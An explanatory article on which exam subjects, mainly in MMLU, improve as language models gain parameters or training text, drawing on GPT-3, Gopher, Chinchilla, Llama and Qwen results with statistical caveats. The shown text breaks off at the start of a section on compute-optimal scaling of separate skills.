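# Knowledge recall and reasoning in large language models: which exam subjects gain from more parameters and more training data

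## What separates recalling a fact from reasoning, and how do exams mix the two?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers often test these models with exam questions written for people, in subjects such as school history, medical licensing and university mathematics. As models grew in the early 2020s, their scores improved far more in history, politics and medicine than in mathematics and formal logic, and it took new training methods to raise the mathematics scores. A common explanation is that some subjects mostly test memory for facts while others mostly test reasoning, and that making a model larger helps memory more. Judging that explanation requires clear definitions of memory and reasoning, and an understanding of how far any exam subject tests one without the other.

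### Size, data and training

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion. Models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and training data is usually measured in tokens. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. For each token, the program performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more per parameter to work out how to change the parameters. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations. With a fixed compute budget, a developer who wants more parameters has to use fewer training tokens, and more parameters may not help the same subjects as more tokens.

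Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Most of a model's knowledge of subjects such as the Thirty Years' War or the liver comes from this stage. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to write a long chain of thought.

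A model produces each token with one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation behind any single token. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one pass therefore cannot, in general, solve problems that need more steps as the input gets longer. A model that writes out a partial result can use it in later passes, so the number of steps can grow with the difficulty of the problem.

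### MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects

Much of the evidence about subjects comes from a single exam, now known as MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it as a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Some fields appear at several levels, so elementary, high school and college mathematics count as three subjects. The released test has 14,042 questions (the paper gives 14,079), with at least 100 in every subject.

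MMLU's designers put 19 subjects under STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), 13 under the humanities, 12 under the social sciences and 13 under "other", which covers most of medicine along with business and general knowledge. STEM makes up a third of the subjects, but *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) counts only 3,153 STEM questions out of 14,042. An average over all questions is therefore mostly an average over law, history, medicine, psychology and similar subjects.

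Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 by few-shot prompting. They gave the model up to five solved questions from the same subject, followed by the new question and the word "Answer:". The solved questions showed the format and did not change the model's parameters. The researchers took as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability. The model could not write out intermediate steps, so it had to do any calculation before producing the letter.

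Random guessing scores 25%, so lucky guesses can make up much of a low score. A model that knew the answer to one question in five and guessed at the rest would score 40%.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that people without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, got 34.5% right. The researchers' expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate, based on the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where the real exam had published one (about 87% for the medical licensing questions) and on educated guesses elsewhere. That figure represents an imaginary panel with a strong specialist for each subject, and errors in the answer key make scores near the top even harder to interpret.

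### A continuum with two ends

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) defines recall as producing a stored fact with little or no transformation, and reasoning as reaching an answer through intermediate steps that combine or transform information. Those steps can include inferring, calculating, comparing, or keeping track of something that changes. Most tasks need some of both, so "recall-heavy" and "reasoning-heavy" describe which end of a continuum a subject is closer to.

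Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly, as a search in which the choice of each step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps. They place comprehension, meaning learned associations that survive a change of wording, between reasoning and word-for-word memorization. Their definition is useful for studying how a model works, but it doesn't fit school exams well, because much of exam physics is putting numbers into a known formula, which involves steps but hardly any search. The looser definition can place such questions between recall and reasoning.

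The distinction between recall and reasoning partly overlaps with an older one between declarative and procedural knowledge. Declarative knowledge consists of facts one can state, such as the capital of France, while procedural knowledge consists of skills one can carry out, perhaps without being able to describe them, such as riding a bicycle. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle called these "knowing that" and "knowing how" in 1945, and the psychologist John Anderson later built a theory of the mind, ACT-R, around the same division. Hendrycks and colleagues found an example of the difference in GPT-3. The model correctly completed a sentence about the order of operations in arithmetic with parentheses, exponents, multiplication and so on, but it answered 3 instead of 4 when given (1 + 1) × 2.

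Declarative and procedural describe the kinds of knowledge a model has learned, while recall and reasoning describe what it does when it answers a question. A model can recall the wording of a rule (declarative knowledge) but not be able to apply it (procedural knowledge). Reasoning through an exam question normally uses both kinds.

### Three invented questions

The question "What is the capital of Burkina Faso? (A) Bamako (B) Niamey (C) Ouagadougou (D) Lomé" mainly tests recall. The answer is C, and the wording gives no clue to a candidate who has never learned the fact. But the multiple-choice format allows a little inference, since someone who knows that the other three cities are the capitals of Mali, Niger and Togo can eliminate them.

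Other questions require reasoning but almost no recall, such as this one: "Every dral is a mip. No mip is a fep. Tov is a dral. Which follows? (A) Tov is a fep. (B) Tov is not a fep. (C) Some feps are drals. (D) Nothing follows about Tov and feps." The nouns are made up, so no fact about the world can help. Tov is a dral and therefore a mip, and no mip is a fep, so Tov is not a fep and the answer is B. The candidate still needs to know English, including exactly what "every" and "no" mean.

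Most science exam questions look more like this one: "A stone falls from rest from a height of 45 metres. Ignoring air resistance, and taking g as 10 m/s², how long does it fall? (A) 1.5 s (B) 3 s (C) 4.5 s (D) 9 s." The candidate has to remember that h = ½gt². Rearranging gives t² = 2h/g = 90/10 = 9, and the square root gives 3 seconds, answer B. A candidate who misremembers the formula as h = gt gets 4.5 and picks C. One who remembers it correctly but forgets to take the root picks D. The first mistake is a failure of recall and the second is a failure of reasoning, but both get zero if the answer is marked only as right or wrong.

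A question's place on the continuum also depends on the model answering it. A model that has seen this exact problem in training can produce "3 s" from memory. Nwadike and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has seen three word problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may complete the next by following a learned pattern.

### Sorting subjects by judgement

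The simplest way to sort subjects is to read the questions and judge whether they test recall or reasoning. Paquin and Jain use the test designers' own subject groups, with the working hypothesis that STEM questions generally require more procedural reasoning and the rest more factual recall. They concede that this division is imperfect. College biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic is nearly all inference but counts as a humanities subject because philosophers teach it.

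A single subject can also mix recall and reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues print a sample college biology question that asks for the share of healthy carriers when one person in 400 has a disease caused by a recessive gene. The candidate must recall the Hardy–Weinberg rule, take the square root of 1/400 to get a gene frequency of 1/20, and compute 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400. Logical fallacies sounds like a reasoning subject, but Nwadike and colleagues point to a question in it that only requires knowing that treating a lack of evidence as proof is called an "appeal to ignorance", a name the candidate can't work out by reasoning.

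Researchers also differ in how they classify tests. Wang and colleagues sorted 24 test sets and put eight at the knowledge end, including QASC, a collection of grade-school science questions that they describe as a test of combining facts. They put MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question, at the reasoning end, while noting that it requires substantial knowledge of its fields. In *From Remembering to Metacognition*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues used Bloom's taxonomy, a scale familiar to teachers that runs from remembering up to creating. They found that most of the popular test sets concentrated on remembering and understanding.

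### Sorting by which hints help

A less subjective method is to give a model part of what it needs to answer a question and see whether its score changes. In *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write two kinds of hint for each question, one listing the separate facts required and the other giving a general plan for solving it without specific facts. They then tested 32 models on each question with the facts, the plan, both, or neither. If a model does poorly in a subject because it lacks facts, supplying them should remove many of its errors, while supplying a plan should help little.

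The score for a hint is (e₀ − e₁)/e₀, where e₀ is the error rate without the hint and e₁ is the error rate with it. If a model gets 50% of the questions wrong without the hint and 40% wrong with it, the score is 0.2, meaning that the hint removed a fifth of the errors. This formula cannot give a score above 1, but the published averages go up to 7.69, so they must have been multiplied by some factor. Ten seems most likely, in which case 3.46 would mean that about 35% of the errors disappeared. The factor does not affect comparisons between rows.

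| Questions | Facts supplied | Plan supplied | Both supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU social sciences | 3.46 | 0.64 | 3.56 |
| MMLU other | 3.05 | 0.06 | 3.49 |
| MMLU humanities | 1.53 | 0.59 | 2.11 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic in words) | 2.15 | 5.14 | 6.68 |
| MATH, level 3 (competition problems) | 4.52 | 1.33 | 6.07 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday situations) | −0.06 | 1.17 | 1.45 |

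In the social sciences, facts removed more than five times as many errors as plans did, and adding the plan to the facts brought almost no further gain. In STEM, the two hints helped about equally, and neither helped much. This pattern fits the idea that social science exams rely heavily on recall, while STEM exams mix recall and reasoning. However, the missing fact in a pure recall question is practically the answer, so a large gain from facts is partly a result of the method. Li and colleagues also report MMLU results by group, so the averages don't show the separate results for college biology or formal logic.

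In the same experiment, among Meta's Llama models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, the larger ones made better use of both hints, and their use of facts improved faster with size. But the models were given these facts, so the result doesn't measure how well they had stored them.

### Sorting by whether written steps help

If a question needs several steps, a model should do better when it can write them out. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared direct answers with answers given after a chain of thought, across 14 models and 20 sets of questions. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from writing out steps came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. Wang and colleagues saw a similar divide, with written steps raising the average reasoning score in 14 of 16 models but the average knowledge score in only nine.

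This test does not sort subjects the way the designers' groups do. Moral scenarios belongs to the humanities and involves no mathematics, but each question describes two acts and requires a verdict on both, and Sprague and colleagues list it among the exceptions that gain from written steps. The equals sign is also a rough marker, because formal logic has its own symbols and a proof can run to many lines without an equals sign.

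The methods disagree most openly about common sense. Wang and colleagues class CommonsenseQA as reasoning, and in the hint experiment plans helped on it while facts did not. But Sprague and colleagues found little or no benefit from written steps on such questions, and Nwadike and colleagues treat one of them, in which a person who wants to go "where the people were" goes to "populated areas", as mere association. The disagreement is reversed for competition mathematics, which counts as reasoning both by judgement and by the benefit of written steps, yet facts helped there more than three times as much as plans. Li and colleagues suspect that their models, which dated from 2023 or earlier, were too weak to follow a plan for a hard problem. If so, a small gain from a plan can mean either that the question needs little reasoning or that it needs more than the model can manage.

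## Which exam subjects improved most when models were made larger?

When Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-3 the MMLU exam in 2020, its largest version scored 69% in US foreign policy but only 26% in college chemistry, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were STEM subjects that depend on mathematics or calculation. It also scored higher in college mathematics (35.0%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%), which is odd by human standards.

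Hendrycks and colleagues speculated that GPT-3 acquires declarative knowledge more easily than procedural knowledge, which would fit its mistake with the order of operations. They did not think this was the whole explanation. GPT-3 was also weak in professional law and moral scenarios, neither of which involves much calculation.

Three smaller versions of GPT-3, with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, averaged between 24.9% and 26.0%, while the version with 175 billion parameters averaged 43.9%. Between 13 and 175 billion parameters, scores rose by 24.8 percentage points in the social sciences and 12.4 in STEM. Humanities scores rose by only 13.7 points, probably because just over half of the humanities questions come from professional law and moral scenarios.

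### Allowing for luck

A correction for guessing removes the points a model would get on average by chance. Suppose a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its score is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (score − 25)/75 when the score is a percentage. GPT-3's 69% in US foreign policy becomes 44/75, or about 59%, and its 26% in college chemistry becomes 1/75, or about 1%.

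This correction assumes that a model either recalls an answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that ruled out two of the four options on every question and guessed between the other two would score 50%. Its corrected score would imply that it recalled a third of the answers, although it recalled none outright.

Scores are also less reliable when an exam has fewer questions. The standard error of a score, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. College mathematics has 100 questions, so GPT-3's 35% has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/100) = 0.048, or 4.8 points. Elementary mathematics has 378 questions and a standard error of 2.4 points. The gap between the two scores is 5.1 points, with a standard error of √(4.8² + 2.4²), or about 5.3, so GPT-3's higher score in college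 mathematics may have been luck.

### The Gopher experiment

Because only one GPT-3 model scored clearly above chance, nobody could trace how each subject improved with size. A year later, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a larger experiment with six models, ranging from 44 million parameters to the 280 billion of the largest, Gopher (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). DeepMind trained each model on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of web pages, books, news and computer code, then compared the models on 152 tasks, including all 57 MMLU subjects. The MMLU tests used much the same few-shot method as Hendrycks and colleagues, again without asking the models to write out their reasoning.

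Gopher beat the best of the smaller models on all but 16 of the 152 tasks. Some of the largest improvements came in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities, while mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense improved less. Common sense had less room for improvement because the smaller models had already done fairly well, but mathematics and logic had plenty.

The MMLU average rose from 29.5% for the 7.1-billion-parameter model to 60.0% for Gopher. The table lists twelve subjects, ordered by points gained.

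| Subject | Questions | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | Gain in points | 280 billion, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 234 | 27.4% | 83.3% | 55.9 | 78% |
| High school US history | 204 | 27.9% | 78.9% | 51.0 | 72% |
| Logical fallacies | 163 | 23.9% | 72.4% | 48.5 | 63% |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 24.0% | 69.0% | 45.0 | 59% |
| College biology | 144 | 27.1% | 70.8% | 43.7 | 61% |
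| Formal logic | 126 | 18.3% | 35.7% | 17.4 | 14% |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 28.5% | 44.5% | 16.0 | 26% |
| Elementary mathematics | 378 | 26.2% | 33.6% | 7.4 | 11% |
| Global facts | 100 | 31.0% | 38.0% | 7.0 | 17% |
| High school physics | 151 | 27.8% | 33.8% | 6.0 | 12% |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 23.0% | 23.7% | 0.7 | −2% |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 28.0% | 25.0% | −3.0 | 0% |

Twenty of the 57 subjects gained more than 40 points, and none of those is mainly mathematical. Seven gained fewer than 10 points, and six of these are mathematics or depend on it: abstract algebra, elementary mathematics, high school mathematics, statistics, physics and machine learning. The same divide appears within single fields. Conceptual physics, which asks about simple principles, rose by 18.8 points, three times as much as high school physics. International law rose by 50.4 points, but professional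 law, where candidates apply rules to detailed cases, rose by only 16.0.

Rae and colleagues concluded that size alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in certain kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Mathematics scores later rose steeply, largely because of changes in how models are trained and how they produce answers.

Global facts, the seventh subject with a small gain, does not fit the pattern. Its questions ask for facts that are hard to work out by reasoning, such as literacy rates and life expectancy in different countries, yet the score rose only from 31% to 38%. With 100 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 points, so the true improvement could be close to zero or twice as large as measured. Medical genetics also has 100 questions, but its gain was about seven standard errors. Virology also relies heavily on recall, and its score rose by a modest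 12.7 points. Recall-heavy subjects gained the most as a group, but not all of them had large gains.

Gopher's score in formal logic was nearly double the smaller model's, partly because the smaller model scored 18.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The next two smaller models scored 26.2% and 17.5%, with no steady trend, so the 18.3% probably reflects luck or a preference for certain answer letters. Measured from 25%, Gopher gained 10.7 points, which is more than luck would easily produce but still leaves formal logic far behind history or marketing.

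### What else changed with size

Rae and colleagues ranked tasks by improvement relative to the starting score, which favors tasks with low starting scores and can give a different order from the gain in points. Formal logic improved by 95% and professional medicine by only 61%, but professional medicine gained more points, rising from 39.7% to 64.0%. The greatest relative gain was in figure-of-speech detection, where the score rose from 16.8% to 52.7%. The paper reports this as a 314% increase, but 52.7 is 314% of 16.8, so the increase is 214%.

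Training compute also grew with size. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so Gopher used about 40 times as much compute as the 7.1-billion-parameter model, and Rae and colleagues attribute its gains to parameters and compute together. The experiment didn't test whether a smaller model would have caught up if it had been trained on more text, using as much compute as Gopher. DeepMind tested that with its next large model, Chinchilla.

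*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment that did hold compute fixed, with 255 models trained at matched budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The gaps between MMLU's academic areas narrowed as scale increased. The gaps between subjects widened in the Gopher results, but even the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model took about 1.3 × 10²² operations to train, over a hundred times the largest budget in the 2025 experiment. Models as small as these 255 usually score close to chance on multiple-choice exams, so the narrowing may not carry over to exam scores at Gopher's size.

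A more serious problem is that the 7.1-billion-parameter model scored near chance in most subjects. This doesn't prove that it lacked the facts. It may have known many of them but been unable to match the right answer to its letter among the four options. Results on RACE, a set of school reading-comprehension exams that supply the passage, are some evidence for this. The same model scored about 31% on RACE, while Gopher scored 71.6% on the high school version and 75.1% on the middle school version. The answers depend mainly on the passage, so a better memory for facts can hardly explain such a large gain.

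Hendrycks and colleagues had seen something similar with UnifiedQA, a model further trained on existing sets of questions and answers. Its 3-billion-parameter version scored 43.7% on MMLU, about the same as the largest GPT-3 and far more than the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3. Further training on question answering could evidently make up for a great deal of size. Some of Gopher's gain in history and marketing may therefore have come from better use of facts that smaller models already contained. The subjects would still differ, because the same improvement did almost nothing for mathematics.

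### True, false and unknown claims

Rae and colleagues found better evidence about stored facts in FEVER, a fact-checking test. Each claim in FEVER has one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough information. They ran the test both with the claim alone and with the relevant evidence supplied.

When the models were given only the claim, accuracy rose steadily with the number of parameters. Comparing the labels in pairs showed that larger models were better mainly at distinguishing supported claims from refuted ones. Size did not help them distinguish refuted claims from claims labelled as having not enough information. When the models were also given the evidence, Gopher did only slightly better than the 7.1-billion-parameter model. Rae and colleagues took this to mean that the larger models had stored more facts but did not have a deeper understanding of misinformation.

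The first half of that conclusion is well supported. If the smaller model nearly matches the larger one once it has the evidence, the missing evidence was probably its main problem. The second half is weaker, because FEVER's labels depend on what its annotators could find in Wikipedia. A model could understand a claim and still be unable to guess whether Wikipedia has enough evidence to settle it.

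### Newer models

By 2025 even small models scored well above chance, which made comparisons between sizes more informative. In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) gave MMLU to 15 models twice, once requiring a single-letter reply ("fast") and once having them reason in writing before answering ("slow"). They treated the fast score as a measure of knowledge and the difference between the slow and fast scores as a measure of reasoning.

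The fast score of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models rose 25.6 points, from 53.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 79.5% with 32 billion. The benefit of written reasoning rose and then fell, at −3.9, 2.1, 4.0, 3.6 and 1.5 points from the smallest model to the largest. In Meta's Llama 3 models, fast scores also rose, from 35.1% to 81.1%, while the benefit of reasoning rose from 0.1 to 5.4 points and then fell to 1.3. Yang and colleagues concluded that size improves knowledge more than reasoning, and that reasoning gains little once a model reaches about 8 billion parameters.

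They also explained where the benefit comes from. Written reasoning can correct a wrong first answer, but it can also talk the model out of a right one, which they call overthinking. The benefit is therefore

(correction rate × share of wrong fast answers) − (overthinking rate × share of right fast answers).

The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters got 32.2% of its fast answers wrong. Reasoning corrected 36.5% of those, which added 11.8 points. Of the 67.8% that were right, it changed 11.4% to wrong answers, which subtracted 7.7 points. The net gain was about 4 points.

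Increasing model size mostly reduced overthinking, in which a model abandons a correct first answer. The smallest Llama model did this with 52.6% of its correct first answers, and the largest with 7.2%. The share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose much less, from 29.4% to 38.1%. QwQ, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, corrected 54.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 33.9% for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Training evidently affected error correction more than size did.

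The formula also shows a weakness in the claim that reasoning levels off. Between the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, the correction rate fell only slightly, from 40.0% to 38.1%. But the share of wrong fast answers fell from 39.7% to 18.9%, so reasoning had about half as many mistakes to correct. Much of the decline in the benefit of reasoning came from the rise in the fast score, and would have happened even if the models reasoned equally well.

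The fast score isn't a pure measure of knowledge either. A model that answers a mathematics problem with a single letter still has to do some calculation unless it remembers the answer, and whatever it does internally counts as knowledge in this method. The Llama scores by subject suggest that this matters:

| Subject | Letter only, 1 billion | Letter only, 70 billion | Written reasoning, 1 billion | Written reasoning, 70 billion |
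|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 43% | 93% | 52% | 93% |
| High school US history | 44% | 94% | 42% | 90% |
| Global facts | 32% | 60% | 30% | 62% |
| High school physics | 20% | 68% | 28% | 77% |
| High school mathematics | 22% | 56% | 27% | 83% |
| Abstract algebra | 27% | 61% | 17% | 71% |
| Formal logic | 35% | 63% | 23% | 67% |

With single-letter answers, high school physics gained 48 points, almost as many as US history. High school mathematics, which had stayed at chance in the Gopher models, gained 34. When the models wrote out their reasoning, mathematics gained 56 points and US history gained 48. History scores were close to the maximum by then, which limited their gain, but greater size clearly helped with mathematics in these models.

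The models differed in more than size, however. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 60.3% with single-letter answers, the same as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, so better training had made up for a much smaller size. Developers may also train models in the same family differently. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that knowledge scores rose more consistently with size within families than reasoning scores did, but they warn that size varies together with training data, architecture and later tuning. They also rescaled knowledge and reasoning scores separately, each to its observed range, so a larger rise on the knowledge scale does not necessarily mean a larger gain in ability.

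Raw point gains are also hard to compare across tests. *BeyondBench* (2025) is a reasoning test designed so that models cannot rely on having seen the questions before. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, scores rose 17.5 points between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and another 22.3 points between 1.7 and 32 billion. The second step multiplied the size by about 19, so returns diminished, but it still added around 17 points per tenfold increase. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a knowledge test, reports only 7.6 points per tenfold increase for Qwen3 and 14.8 for its successor, Qwen3.5. The two tests differ in difficulty, so these figures don't prove that size helps reasoning more. Gains on the knowledge test were also smaller among the largest models, so diminishing returns are not limited to reasoning.

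### A study that seems to find the opposite

Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, concluded that larger models are better at carrying out procedures but don't have more knowledge. Marín tested two older families of open models, OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 6.9 billion). Scores on 250 MMLU questions from college mathematics, high school mathematics and abstract algebra stayed at 19–20% at every size, while accuracy in multi-digit arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31% as the models grew.

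Much of the disagreement is over how to classify the questions. Marín classes the MMLU mathematics questions as knowledge-intensive, while most other researchers class them as reasoning. Gopher also did not improve in high school mathematics or abstract algebra, so the two sets of results agree on these subjects.

Scores were probably flat in large part because the models performed close to chance. GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters scored near 25%, the chance level, in all four groups of MMLU subjects, including the social sciences, where the largest version did best. Flat scores among models of roughly this size therefore cannot show that larger models would do no better in a subject. Marín also did not test history, medicine or any other recall-heavy MMLU subject, so it is unclear whether knowledge in general had stopped improving or the models could not handle the exam.

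Random guessing does not fully explain the scores, though. The seven OPT models all scored between 19.2% and 20.4%. If they had guessed independently on the 250 questions, each score would have had a standard error of 2.7 points, and the seven scores would typically have spread over about seven points. The models probably kept choosing the same letter, which was correct for about a fifth of the questions. Letter preferences may also explain why the 1.4-billion-parameter Gopher model scored only 12.1% in human aging.

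Marín also cites the loss, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct output. On the mathematics questions, the loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1 as the models grew, which Marín interprets as growing confidence in wrong answers. If the loss was computed on the answer letter, as the paper's formula suggests, the typical probability of the correct letter rose from about 4.5% to 12%. A model that divided its probability evenly among A, B, C and D would give the correct letter 25%, for a loss of 1.39. The larger models may only have learned that some letter should come next, without learning which one.

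The arithmetic test apparently used open-answer questions, since the smallest models got almost nothing right. Without a 25% score from guessing to obscure early progress, the test showed that larger models improved at a procedural skill even though their MMLU mathematics scores did not change.

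## Which subjects improve most with more training text?

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compares two DeepMind models, Chinchilla and Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) but was trained on almost five times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion). The two took roughly the same compute to train, about 5.9 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher by the rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

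### Chinchilla and Gopher compared

Scores rose in 51 of the 57 subjects, stayed the same in two (machine learning and medical genetics) and fell in four. The table lists the six subjects that gained most, the four that fell and two mathematics subjects. The last column gives the standard error of the change.

| Subject | Questions | Gopher | Chinchilla | Change in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
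| Human sexuality | 131 | 67.2% | 86.3% | +19.1 | 5.1 |
| Conceptual physics | 235 | 49.4% | 67.2% | +17.8 | 4.5 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 56.3% | 70.4% | +14.1 | 5.8 |
| Prehistory | 324 | 67.6% | 81.2% | +13.6 | 3.4 |
| International law | 121 | 77.7% | 90.9% | +13.2 | 4.6 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 44.5% | 56.5% | +12.0 | 1.8 |
| High school mathematics | 270 | 23.7% | 31.9% | +8.2 | 3.8 |
| Elementary mathematics | 378 | 33.6% | 41.5% | +7.9 | 3.5 |
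| Formal logic | 126 | 35.7% | 33.3% | −2.4 | 6.0 |
| Moral scenarios | 895 | 40.2% | 36.5% | −3.7 | 2.3 |
| Econometrics | 114 | 43.0% | 38.6% | −4.4 | 6.5 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 37.0% | 32.0% | −5.0 | 6.7 |

Scores fell by five questions each in college mathematics and econometrics, and by three in formal logic. These losses are smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. The moral scenarios score fell by 33 questions, or 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real decline. These calculations treat the two models' answers as independent. If the models tended to get the same questions right, the true standard errors are smaller and the evidence for a decline in moral scenarios is stronger.

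With 57 subjects, a few scores would probably fall by chance even if every subject truly improved. A subject with 100 questions and a true gain of 7 points would still show a fall about one time in seven. But chance falls should be no more common in reasoning-heavy subjects than in others, and these four are mostly reasoning-heavy. In college mathematics, econometrics and formal logic combined, correct answers fell from 131 to 118 out of 340, a drop of 3.8 points with a standard error of 3.7. That result is almost three standard errors below a gain of 7 points. These subjects probably gained less than most, although selecting them because they fell exaggerates the difference.

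BIG-bench, a large collection of tests contributed by many researchers, shows a similar pattern. Chinchilla averaged 65.1% on 62 of the tasks, against Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on only four, including mathematical induction and logical arguments.

More training text still helped with mathematics. Scores in elementary and high school mathematics each rose by about 8 points, roughly twice their standard errors. Across these two subjects, abstract algebra, statistics and college mathematics, correct answers rose from 361 to 433 out of 1,064, a gain of 6.8 points with a standard error of 2.1, despite a loss in college mathematics. After correction for guessing, the combined score rose from about 12% to 21%. Increasing model size alone had added almost nothing in high school mathematics.

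The gains from more training text were also spread much more evenly across subject groups than the gains from size. The average gain per subject was 7.0 points in STEM, 7.3 in the humanities, 7.6 in the social sciences and 6.3 in the "other" group. In GPT-3, greater size had helped the social sciences twice as much as STEM. Professional law, which had gained relatively little from size in the Gopher models, accounted for 184 of Chinchilla's roughly 1,060 additional correct answers.

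Chinchilla also recalled facts better than Gopher. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that the models had to answer from memory, it scored 31.5% after seeing five examples, against 24.5% for Gopher. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it scored 73.2% against 63.6%. Chinchilla has only a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so Gopher's lower scores were not due to a shortage of parameters.

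Besides the amount of text and the size of the model, DeepMind changed the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), the proportions of the training mixture and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Gopher's tokenizer applied a standard clean-up that turns a superscript 2 into an ordinary 2, so 3² becomes 32. Chinchilla's tokenizer left out this step, which Hoffmann and colleagues note particularly helps with mathematics and chemistry, so some of the gain in mathematics may come from this change. A larger body of text may also contain more of the test questions. DeepMind trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the subject scores would vary between two identical training runs.

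### Finding the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues chose Chinchilla's size after training more than 400 smaller models. One of their methods used equal-compute curves.

A fixed compute budget of, for example, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 40 million parameters on 25 billion tokens, one with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with a billion parameters on only a billion tokens. The researchers train a range of such models and plot the loss of each against its size. The loss is high at both ends, because the smallest models have too few parameters to capture the patterns in the text and the largest were trained on too little text. The lowest point on the curve is the compute-optimal split between parameters and tokens for that budget.

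The researchers repeated this for nine budgets, up to 3 × 10²¹ operations, and fitted a trend through the lowest points. The best number of parameters grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51. With 100 times the compute, a developer should therefore use about ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. OpenAI had earlier advised putting most additional compute into larger models, which helps explain why Gopher was so large. For Gopher's budget, the new estimates of the best size ranged from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

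Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. The formula gives 0.05 for parameters and 0.25 for text for Gopher, and 0.08 and 0.16 for Chinchilla. Cutting the parameters to a quarter raised the loss by about 0.03, while the additional text lowered it by about 0.09.

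These figures describe general text, and the best split between parameters and training tokens is still uncertain at the largest compute budgets. *Skaling* (2026) extrapolates several estimates to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times beyond its data. A Chinchilla-type formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while estimates taken more directly from the measured losses give 20 to 40. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used equal-compute curves to estimate an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

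*Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* found that gaps between academic areas narrowed as parameters and training text grew together, with compute split optimally between them. For models trained on Nemotron-CC, one of three datasets, the loss on MMLU answers fell from 2.45 to 1.56 in STEM and from 3.16 to 1.61 in the humanities as training compute rose from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. The final loss in the humanities was 12% higher than in STEM for models trained on filtered web pages, but within 5% of it for models trained on a collection that includes many academic and legal documents.

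### Different splits for facts and code

The split of compute between parameters and training data that works best for general text may not be best for every skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) drew separate equal-compute curves for factual questions and for code. They used nine budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured the loss on the correct answer, which changes more smoothly in small models than the number of right answers.

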